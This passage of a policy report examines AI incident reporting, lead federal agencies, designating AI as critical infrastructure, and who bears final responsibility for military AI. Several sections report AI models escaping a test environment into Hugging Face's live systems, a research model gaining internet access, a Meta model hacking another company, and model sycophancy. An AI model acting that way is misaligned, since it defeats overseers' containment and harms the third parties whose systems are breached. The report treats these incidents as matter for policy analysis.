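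The company in the example would have to tell the Pentagon by Thursday morning, even if its research network held no defence information. If the investigation also found a serious flaw in the model, the company would have seven days to report it, starting when it knew the flaw was material. A company could spend a month deciding whether a flaw is material, so the rules would need to limit that time too.

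If the threshold were based on money spent rather than a contract's ceiling, a company could supply an important model and still fall below it. A developer that stopped selling to the Pentagon could also fall outside the rules, even while intelligence agencies or hospitals used its models. The reports would go to the defence secretary, so civilian users would depend on the Pentagon to warn them.

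The bill doesn't appear to have had a committee vote, and there is no public sign that its text has been added to the annual defence bill, its most likely route into law. The nearest counterpart is Section 1513 of the previous year's defence act, but that section concerns preventive standards. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

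### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had got out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed the environment was isolated.

Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this moves the blame away from people. OpenAI chose to lower the safeguards, failed to seal the environment, and asked the models to find complicated routes through a computer system, which they did. On that view, the failure was in containment, which any organisation that runs such tests can improve without building a frontier model.

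OpenAI was running the test, so it was in the best position to notice the escape. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, which suggests there were warning signs before the models reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face, whose systems were broken into, had no say in the decision to run the test.

OpenAI also decided what to tell the public. American law probably didn't require an announcement. CIRCIA wasn't in force, the defence clause covers protected information and critical military work, and California's definition is mostly limited to incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The company deserves some credit for disclosing the incident anyway, although it would have been hard to keep secret once another company's systems were involved.

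*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by 5 August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that neither side had made public. The companies proposed ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Around the same time, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company.

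There are good reasons to keep the technical details of an escape secret while other models might repeat it, but weaker reasons to keep the response secret. A company in Hugging Face's position needs to know whom to call if it finds another developer's model in its systems, and whether that developer has to help.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI detected the problem, ordered the pause and decided when to end it, without needing anyone's permission. It had announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August.

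According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now runs frontier training without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to continually test the barriers around it. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

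This is good evidence for leaving the first response to the company, because no government office could have recognised the problem and stopped the training within 35 seconds. The pause is much weaker evidence that companies will always stop when they should, because it covered research and evaluation, and existing customers could keep using the models they had. A company would find it harder to switch off a profitable service.

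Stopping a deployed model can also do harm that its developer can't see. Suppose the developer finds a dangerous flaw and halts the model everywhere within 35 seconds. Staff officers using it to draft reports would lose an afternoon's work, but a hospital might lose a system in the middle of an emergency. The developer may know only that both are customers of the same cloud company.

OpenAI's chief executive signed the accord on AI safety with President Trump on 29 September, while the pause was still in force. In December the six signatories agreed on dates for meeting the accord's commitments. By the end of that month, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board review by then, according to Stan (2026), in *White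 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of these commitments sets a deadline for reporting an incident to the government or to customers.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. No company's systems had failed, and the companies said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

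VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei says the conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

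Most organisations that use the affected cryptography first heard of the problem on 2 December. The NSA said that day that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use, and it urged a faster move to the new standards, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cyber security agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

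The companies and the government consulted closely on what to disclose and when. Some delay was sensible, because a bank may need years to replace its encryption, while a hostile intelligence service could start looking for the same weakness the day it learned that one existed. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how long they waited.

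It is less clear whether the government tried to stop the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause it and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports a request, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

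The joint statement mentions no pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Officials probably asked for some kind of restraint, since two news organisations reported it, but the terms are uncertain. Both reports describe a request, which a company could have refused.

VandeHei says some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause would have reduced that risk by leaving fewer researchers and files exposed. But defenders need to know which systems are weak, and another country's researchers may already be working on the same problem. Limiting the work to a small, well-guarded team is more defensible than stopping it, as long as the team can still warn people who need to replace their encryption.

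VandeHei goes further and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, the voluntary review that President Trump set up in June works more like a licensing requirement than its text suggests. He doesn't name the models or his sources, so the claim needs more evidence.

### A federal lead or the company in command?

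A company can see only its own systems, so if someone steals its model weights, it may not know that the same group broke into a competitor a week earlier, or that a military command is about to use the model in an operation. The FBI or the NSA might know both. The company also has reasons to delay reporting, because it could lose customers and contracts if news of the theft got out. A single federal lead could collect one report, pass it to everyone who needs it and decide when to warn the public.

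The week of the encryption warnings is the best recent argument for giving one office authority over public announcements. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical and which had nothing to do with the secret weaknesses. On Wednesday, the NSA urged everyone to upgrade immediately, and eight technology companies backed it. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and cryptocurrency prices plunged. By Saturday, an official was assuring people that they didn't need to hoard food. A single office could have explained on Wednesday that the two discoveries were unrelated.

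Choosing that office is harder. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models and handle a crisis in encryption. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it can gain from a weakness that harms everyone else. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. After someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA did warn the public in December 2026, but a lead agency shouldn't have to choose between its own spying and other people's security.

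CISA has no such conflict, and it will receive the CIRCIA reports, but it has less experience with frontier models. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, brings together several senior officials. But its agreements with the companies are voluntary, and a committee is a poor substitute for an office staffed around the clock.

The main argument for leaving command with the company is that it understands its systems better than officials do. Officials have already misunderstood these systems. Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could shut down a model that the company had no way to reach. In June the Commerce Department's response to a flaw in Fable's safeguards also took Mythos away from people using it for defence. A federal commander who gave technical orders during an incident could easily make similar mistakes, with less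 time to correct them.

Companies may also delay reporting if the office they report to can punish them, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic told the government about the encryption weaknesses while it was still in a legal fight with the Pentagon, so a bad relationship doesn't always stop a company from reporting. But those weaknesses weren't Anthropic's fault, and a company whose own carelessness had let a thief in would have more to lose by reporting.

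The response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests a way to divide the work, in which the company operates the equipment and the government can tell it to stop. BP had the equipment and engineers to close its damaged well, and the government didn't. But officials also depended on BP for much of their data, and for about a month they used an estimate of 5,000 barrels a day when the true flow was more than ten times higher. By July the government had its own team of scientists. After BP fitted a cap, officials let it keep the well shut for a day at a time while they checked the pressure readings.

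In the example of the stolen weights, the developer should cut off the thief's access on Monday morning without waiting for anyone's approval. It should then call one federal office, which would tell the agencies that run copies of the model and ask the attorney general whether to delay Tuesday's public filing. Each agency would decide whether its own users could manage without the model. Once the immediate danger had passed, investigators independent of the developer and the lead office would establish what had happened. Air accident investigations already work roughly this way. The aircraft's maker supplies engineers and data, but the National Transportation Safety Board writes the conclusions.

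The division is harder to maintain if the company refuses to act, as David Sacks says Anthropic did in June. The government then resorted to export law, which was poorly suited to a safety flaw. A federal lead would need legal power to order a short halt, with a deadline for showing its evidence and a duty to consider how the halt would affect hospitals, military commands and allies. Congress hasn't given any office that power, and the Banks–Gillibrand bill, as described, covers reporting and guidance, not halts.

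## Whether AI should be designated critical infrastructure

The president could give AI a lead federal agency by designating it critical infrastructure, alongside dams, hospitals and the electricity grid. A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. The homeland security secretary can recommend a new sector, but the president decides whether to add it.

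AI isn't one of the 16. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI called on the president to add it.

### What designation does

Every critical infrastructure sector has a lead agency, or sector risk management agency. The Energy Department leads for energy, and CISA leads for eight sectors, including information technology. The lead agency shares warnings with a council of companies from its sector and plans for emergencies with them. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designated industries get federal services, often free, such as help with incidents, security software and real-time threat intelligence.

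ARI wants the lead agency to develop security standards for the whole AI stack and to identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess the threats to AI and share what they could with the industry.

Designation doesn't create binding security rules by itself. Water has been a designated sector for more than two decades. In March 2023 its lead agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. Three states sued, a federal appeals court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. Large power companies must follow cybersecurity rules, but only because Congress authorised mandatory standards for the grid in 2005.

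Designating an AI company as critical infrastructure wouldn't guarantee its service, because the company could still go bankrupt, retire a model or turn a customer away. Designation might make a priority order under the Defense Production Act easier to justify, because the Act counts the protection of critical infrastructure as part of national defence.

ARI also says designation would bring AI companies under CIRCIA, the incident reporting law. But the rule CISA proposed in 2024 would probably have covered large developers that sell to the government even without designation, so this would change less than it seems to.

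CISA has a framework for deciding whether an industry should become a sector. The case for designating AI needs all four of its criteria to hold:

- AI is a coherent sector, whose parts provide common functions.
- Disrupting it would have debilitating effects.
- Existing laws and policies don't manage its risks adequately.
- It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

### Is AI a single sector?

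ARI's proposed sector consists of the organisations, facilities and technologies "whose primary purpose is the development, training, deployment, and operation of AI systems". It would include every layer of the AI stack, from chips to delivery software.

The phrase "primary purpose" could exclude companies that matter to national security and include ones that don't. Amazon's cloud hosts shops, banks and films as well as AI, so AI may not be its primary purpose, even though Maven would stop without that cloud. A ten-person company whose AI writes wedding speeches would clearly be in the sector. ARI proposes that CISA and NIST sort systems by how advanced they are, where people use them and how much harm they could do. That would probably produce a sensible list, but the list would be based on risk, and whether a system counts as AI would matter little.

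The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, objects more broadly that officials can already classify nearly anything as critical infrastructure. It calls the policy a "rickety construction" that is unfit for regulating AI. This is a good argument against basing binding rules on the label, but it matters less if the aim is only to get companies and officials talking.

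Other proposals are narrower. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector. At a House hearing in April, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) suggested combining data centres with cloud providers, since the same companies often own both. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 63 percent of the market, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Data centres are easier to define than AI, but neither proposal would clearly cover a developer that rents its computing power, so the theft of its model weights could fall outside the new sector.

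### Would losing it be debilitating?

ARI cites an attack on Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations. According to ARI, the instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. ARI also cites NIST's concern about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes at the same time. If several banks used one model to judge loans, for example, a flaw in it could lead them all to refuse the same creditworthy customers.

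Much of ARI's other evidence measures how widely people use AI, not what would happen if it stopped. Federal AI contracts grew by almost 150 percent in the year to August 2023, to $675 million. But if the Food and Drug Administration lost its AI tools for a week, its staff could still read drug applications. An outage is serious when the function can't wait and users can't get a replacement in time. Most customers who lost Fable 5 in June had a replacement.

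ARI also points out that most AI data centres have backup power for only a short time, and that the large transformers supplying them can take months or years to replace. This is a weakness, but the transformers already belong to the energy sector, which has a lead agency and binding rules.

The legal definition of critical infrastructure is based on the harm that losing a system would cause, so the government needn't wait for a disaster to designate one. The big cloud services would almost certainly meet the definition today because so many hospitals, banks and military systems run on them. A single frontier model probably wouldn't, unless an organisation has built a vital system around it, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

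### Do existing arrangements already cover it?

Data centres and cloud companies are already part of the information technology sector. Scott Algeier, head of the sector's information-sharing centre, told the April hearing that data centres "are integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions" and that his organisation has a special group for them. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said the current framework doesn't make clear which agency would lead the response to an attack on a data centre (CyberScoop). Both may be right, because a company can take part in these discussions without knowing which agency to call after an attack. If that is the problem, the president could name a lead agency for data centre attacks without creating a new sector.

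CISA suggested evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy, which covers industries based on biology, as possible critical infrastructure sectors, but President Biden added neither when he renewed the framework in 2024. Senior officials said space was already too much a part of other sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy weren't unique enough.

ARI replies that AI has unusual risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights, and that no regulator has authority over it comparable to the Federal Communications Commission's authority over satellite communications. ARI is right about the regulators, since no general federal security rule covers the systems where companies build their models. But it doesn't address the officials' reason for leaving out space. ARI itself argues that AI is now used throughout finance, energy and government, which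 makes it even harder to separate from other sectors than satellites are.

Designation also can't make up for a missing regulator, as the water sector's experience shows. ARI partly recognises this, since it asks Congress to have CISA set up a task force to audit data centres and develop enforceable standards. Congress could do that without designating a new sector.

The administration has also begun some of the cooperation that a sector designation would bring. According to the Brennan Center, President Trump's executive order of 2 June created an "AI security clearinghouse", in which developers and infrastructure operators work together to find and fix software flaws.

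### Would coordination help?

Coordination would mainly help by letting a federal lead warn one developer about an attack on another. Jessica Maksimov, an ARI author, told CyberScoop that CISA should lead because the law gives it a mission across all sectors and it already manages eight of them.

Hayden expects agencies to compete to be the lead agency for AI. He says the whole government has to agree on the choice, and that the effort to designate space as critical infrastructure stalled over which agency would be responsible for it. Under Trump, the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more say over AI than CISA. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) describes a similar fight in May over whether Commerce should test advanced models.

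CISA is also poorly equipped to take on more work. It lost about a third of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term. In September it had about 250 recruits waiting for security clearances, and the homeland security secretary had promised to refill about 600 posts (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has also cut back its help to infrastructure operators. Trump's nominee to run CISA, Michael LoSapio, is Palantir's chief information security officer. If CISA led an AI sector, he would be responsible for companies that probably included his former employer.

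The oil and gas industry's recent experience is another reason to doubt that designation ensures cooperation. Companies used to discuss cyber threats with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), whose meetings didn't have to be open to the public. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem abolished it in March 2025. The oil and gas sector then stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to FDD (2026). The industry was still designated critical infrastructure, but companies no longer had the legal protection that had made them willing to talk.

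CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in July 2026. CISA runs it and appoints its members, and it has separate councils for sectors, industries, regions and urgent threats that cross sectors (CyberScoop). It lacks CIPAC's liability protections (Smart Cities Dive). An AI company deciding whether to disclose a serious flaw to its competitors and the government would care more about those protections than about whether AI was designated a critical infrastructure sector.

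An industry can also organise without being designated critical infrastructure. Space companies have their own information-sharing centre, and CISA was discussing plans for one for AI in February 2026 (CyberScoop). Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, warns against telling AI companies to "function like the other 16 sectors", because those sectors work so differently from one another.

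### Could it increase surveillance of critics?

Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for AI to be designated critical infrastructure. His sources say the main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticise AI, because companies and federal law enforcement could share more information about them. Opposition to data centres is widespread, so this could affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

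There is some evidence that companies already watch protesters. The American Prospect found an Anthropic job advertisement for someone to track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". The company doesn't need a designation to do this, and designation wouldn't give the FBI new powers to search or wiretap anyone. But it would create regular meetings, some closed to the public, where a company could pass on what it had collected. If a data centre operator reported a plan to cut a power line and included a list of everyone who attended a legal protest outside the building, an agency would have a good reason to keep the warning but not the list.

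Boguslaw's claim about the main purpose goes further than his evidence for it, which comes from unnamed sources. The ARI paper he discusses concentrates on attacks and stolen models, and ARI usually argues for stricter rules on AI companies. The worry is still reasonable, and the government could reduce it by barring companies from sharing information about lawful protest and by having an inspector general check the files, which is more necessary because the meetings are closed.

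### Where the administration and industry stood in late 2026

Trump had not designated AI as critical infrastructure by late November, and CISA's leaders were moving away from sectors altogether. Nick Andersen, its acting director, said in March that relationships rather than fixed designations should decide which agency takes the lead with an industry (CyberScoop). He has also said that CISA will concentrate on the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm (GovCIO Media, *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). In September the agency was looking for generalists who could "pivot from day to day" (Geller (2026), *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*).

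The White House has focused on getting infrastructure operators to use AI for cyber defence. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross encouraged this in September but told chief executives to monitor their AI agents (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). CISA has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

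Industry is divided. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group, told the April hearing that data centre companies would benefit from their own council, while Algeier saw them as already included. BSA, which represents software companies, praised ANCHOR-CI.

Kolasky expects the government to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic eventually, and Hayden thinks frontier models will be covered in a new sector or an existing one. ANCHOR-CI offers a quick way to do this because it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could use it to bring the main AI developers into the information technology sector without defining AI or settling a dispute over a new lead agency. This seems a better first step than creating a 17th sector, although neither would create binding duties.

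### How Britain and the EU assign duties

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Like an American designation, this brought government attention and help but no new legal duties. Legal duties come from separate laws, as they do in the EU.

| Regime | Who is covered | What is binding | Who inspects | Is an AI model provider inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
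| UK designation, 2024 | Data centres | Nothing by itself | Nobody | No |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in 2025 | Essential services, cloud companies, larger data centres, outside IT contractors and designated critical suppliers | Security measures, and a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours | Ofcom for data centres, the information regulator for cloud and IT contractors, and others by sector | Only if it runs a covered service or a regulator designates it |
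| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including cloud and data centres | Security measures, continuity plans, and a first warning within 24 hours | National authorities | Not by name, but perhaps as a cloud service |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms, and technology suppliers critical to them | Tests, contract terms and exit plans for the firms, and oversight for the suppliers | Financial supervisors | As a supplier, yes, but supervisors inspect it directly only if they designate it |

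The British bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company uses the building only for itself. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers could also order a covered company to act against a threat to national security. Many of the details depend on later regulations.

Regulators could designate a supplier as critical if its failure could disrupt an essential service and significantly affect the economy or daily life. If most English hospitals used one company's model to decide which patients to see first, the health regulator could designate the developer, which would then have legal security duties even if it owned no data centre. This approach avoids defining an AI sector, but it works only if a regulator notices such reliance before something goes wrong.

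The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, lists cloud and data centre companies but not model developers. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet might count as a cloud service, although it could argue that it sells answers rather than computing power. Developers of the most capable models would still face a cybersecurity requirement under the EU's AI Act, even if NIS2 did not cover them. NIS2 leaves national security and defence to the member states, so it would do little for a European version of Maven.

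The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A bank that relies on an outside technology service for an important function must have a tested plan for leaving that service. European supervisors also oversee the suppliers that many financial firms share. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so supervisors could examine the cloud service that runs a bank's AI model more easily than the model itself.

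The supervisors can inspect a listed supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate. They can't force it to follow their security recommendations, but as a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using it. The threat of losing all its European bank customers at once is probably more persuasive than a fine, though carrying it out would cause the kind of disruption the law is meant to prevent.

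### Regulating the uses of AI

Kolasky's proposal, in the December 2026 Carnegie paper by Pendleton and colleagues, starts with the organisations that use AI in critical sectors, such as power companies, water utilities and transport operators. It applies lessons from earlier technologies to how these organisations adopt AI. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper calls for governments and companies to build in resilience now, before it becomes too expensive to change course.

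Suppose a water utility uses an AI model to set the dose of chlorine. Under ARI's plan, a federal agency would work with the model's developer. A duty on the use of AI would instead require the utility to show that it can supply safe water when the model stops or gives a wrong answer. The utility might set limits in the pump's controller that no software can override, keep an operator on shift who can set the dose by hand, and practise switching to manual dosing twice a year.

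Government guidance already advises operators to test AI before using it, keep people in charge of dangerous actions and make sure that a failed model doesn't disrupt critical operations (Utility Dive). OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, also argues for making operational resilience a central aim of AI security policy. The coalition represents companies concerned with the security of industrial control systems. But guidance isn't binding, and a utility short of money may put off drills that inspectors don't check.

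A duty on users works whatever the cause of the failure. The utility's manual controls would help just as much if the developer went bankrupt, a storm cut off the data centre or the Commerce Department sent another letter. The plant's operators also know how long it can manage without the model, which the developer usually doesn't.

Its main weakness is that many users are small. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve a few thousand people or fewer. A town with three employees at its treatment plant can't examine a frontier model or persuade OpenAI to change its contract. Users also can't see one another's dependencies, so a hundred utilities could each have a sensible plan without knowing that they all rely on the same backup provider.

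DORA deals with this by putting duties on banks and giving supervisors oversight of the suppliers those banks share. The United States could do something similar by requiring a tested fallback in each critical sector and having one agency examine the few AI and cloud companies that most of those sectors use. Power regulators already have much of the authority they would need over utilities, but water regulators and any agency inspecting the suppliers would need a new law from Congress.

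## Who should bear final responsibility

Final responsibility means having the final say when a company and a military command disagree about a model, and answering for the decision afterwards. Rules that assign operators and suppliers tasks such as testing backups and reporting thefts don't settle who makes that decision. One party can make it while another answers for it, as when an official takes the blame for a supplier's choice. A company can also make a choice for which nobody can hold it to account.

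There are four main proposals for assigning final responsibility. Most people in the debate combine parts of several, but the arguments are easier to test separately.

### The government commands and companies supply

The Trump administration takes this view, and so do some of its opponents. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, argues for much of it in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), written for a Washington think tank. The argument runs:

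1. Voters choose the people who run the government, and nobody votes for a company's directors.
2. Only the government is responsible for keeping the country safe, and commanders answer for what their forces do.
3. People who answer for a decision must be free to make it.
4. A supplier that adds limits beyond the law takes over part of that decision.
5. A company may therefore decline to sell, but once it has sold a model, the government decides how to use it.

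An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) compares an AI company to a mechanic who tunes a fighter jet but has no say over its flight path. Toh and Mullins report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company".

Elections give the president a better claim than a company has, but not a better one than Congress has. The Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, though Congress has made very few about AI. Neuberger objects to company limits that go beyond what Congress and the courts have decided is appropriate, but they haven't decided anything about many uses of AI, such as searching the personal data that agencies can buy. In the 1952 steel mills case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president who acts while Congress is silent is in a "zone of twilight", where it is uncertain who has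 authority.

Supporters can reply that someone has to decide in the meantime, and that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This argument is convincing when it concerns how the military uses a model it already has, but it doesn't show that a company must sell without conditions, because the government can buy from someone else. It also depends on voters finding out what the government did, which is hard if the use is classified. Neuberger therefore wants agencies to disclose enough for an informed citizen to judge whether the agencies respect the Constitution.

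Officials may also have to answer for a system they can't inspect. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security, holds commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for keeping the use of AI within the Constitution and privacy law. The memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce this in court, so these officials answer mainly to their superiors and to Congress. Robert Dees, a retired major general, objects that companies still control how the models are trained and tested (Dees (2026), in *A retired general's warning*).

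Military commanders already answer for people whose minds they can't read. A squadron commander, for example, relies on training records, test flights and the power to ground a pilot. For an AI model, the equivalents are the developer's test results, independent trials, a log of what the model did and a way to stop it. An agency without these can still take the blame, but it has little chance of preventing mistakes.

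The Pentagon may be losing some of this ability. Its latest budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Governance as a “Blocker”*, an article on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are also shrinking the workforce that oversees the department's contracts.

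Neuberger adds that the government lacks the developers' knowledge of how models fail. One failure is sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. If a planner says the northern route looks safest, the model may confidently agree, whether or not it is. A planner who knew about sycophancy would ask again without giving an opinion.

### Companies keep a right to set limits

Anthropic's position in its dispute with the Pentagon is the best-known example. In general form, the argument is:

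1. A developer knows better than its customers how its model can fail.
2. AI makes some harmful uses possible that the law doesn't yet forbid.
3. A developer shares the blame if someone uses its model to do harm.
4. Nobody should have to take part in work they consider unsafe or wrong.
5. A developer may therefore limit how customers use its model, and stop supplying those who ignore the limits.

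In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. Neuberger replies that developers know the model but lack the knowledge of the mission that comes from classified intelligence and experience with military principles such as proportionality, which limits the harm an attack may do to civilians.

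A warning about reliability doesn't require that knowledge. A tyre maker can say that a tyre fails above 150 miles per hour without knowing where the driver is going. This argument supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on mass surveillance, which is mainly a judgement about how much power a government should have over its citizens. Engineers can explain what a model could do with millions of records, but they have no special authority on whether the government should use it that way. Neuberger thinks Anthropic should have taken its concern to Congress. A company can do that and still decline the work while Congress considers the issue.

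Developers share the blame only in part. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal in February, users organised a boycott, and hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. OpenAI amended its terms within days, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). Customers and staff can put pressure on a company, but people injured by its product may have no remedy. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved the design, the product matched it and the company warned of dangers it knew about. It is unclear how this would apply to a general-purpose AI model, but the warning condition at least gives companies a reason to disclose flaws.

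A company that can refuse to continue a service should give its customers notice and help them switch, because they have built their work around its product. Doctors and lawyers have a similar duty. They can usually stop serving a patient or client, but not during an operation or on the eve of a trial. AI developers have this duty only if their contracts require it.

A long notice period could make the right to refuse worthless. A company that believed the military was misusing its model might have to keep helping for nine months. A contract could avoid this by requiring the company to continue only the uses both sides had accepted. But if the government ran its own copy of the model, the company would have to take the government's word that the disputed use had stopped.

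In wartime, the government may prevent a company from withdrawing its AI. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### Legislation fixes the duties of both

Supporters of legislation think the government and the companies are both the wrong people to write these rules:

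1. Surveillance and lethal force affect everyone, so elected lawmakers should make the rules about them in public.
2. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it in private.
3. A law still applies when the president or the supplier changes.
4. American law has long put special duties on essential industries with few suppliers, such as railways and power companies.
5. Congress should therefore decide what the government may do with AI and what its suppliers owe it.

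In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that a company's limits can't restrain the government for long, because the government can buy an unrestricted model elsewhere.

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, calls the present system "regulation by contract". OpenAI's amended terms, for example, bar anyone from "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign agent's contacts and the answer included 300 Americans, the contract doesn't make clear whether that would count as intentional. The government would interpret the term first, and any remedy for OpenAI could come months or years later. Under prototype agreements like those of July 2025, the parties have only the dispute procedure they negotiated.

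OpenAI says it also keeps control of safety software that can block forbidden uses. That could work better than a lawsuit because it acts before harm occurs. But Tillipman asks whether the software or the contract's "any lawful use" clause would prevail if the software blocked a lawful use.

Contract terms can spread beyond the military because the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has already proposed a similar clause. In *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, Goodwin and Salem (2026) object that procurement lacks the public comment that normally comes with a new regulation. They suggest following section 889 of the 2019 defence act, in which Congress restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies and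 agencies then wrote the detailed rules.

Contracts are a good way to carry out a rule that Congress has made. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that procurement can turn legal aims into technical requirements before anyone uses a system. For example, if a law says that the military must keep records of how AI chose a target, the contract could specify which records to keep and for how long. But contracts are a poor way to decide whether the government should have a power at all, because the people affected have no part in the negotiation.

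Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, suggest borrowing two rules from railway and utility regulation. A nondiscrimination rule would require AI suppliers to serve all customers on equal terms. Structural separation would stop a cloud company from also developing models, much as the law once barred railways from owning companies whose coal they carried. Another utility rule, which bars interstate gas pipeline companies from abandoning a service without federal approval, would do more for continuity.

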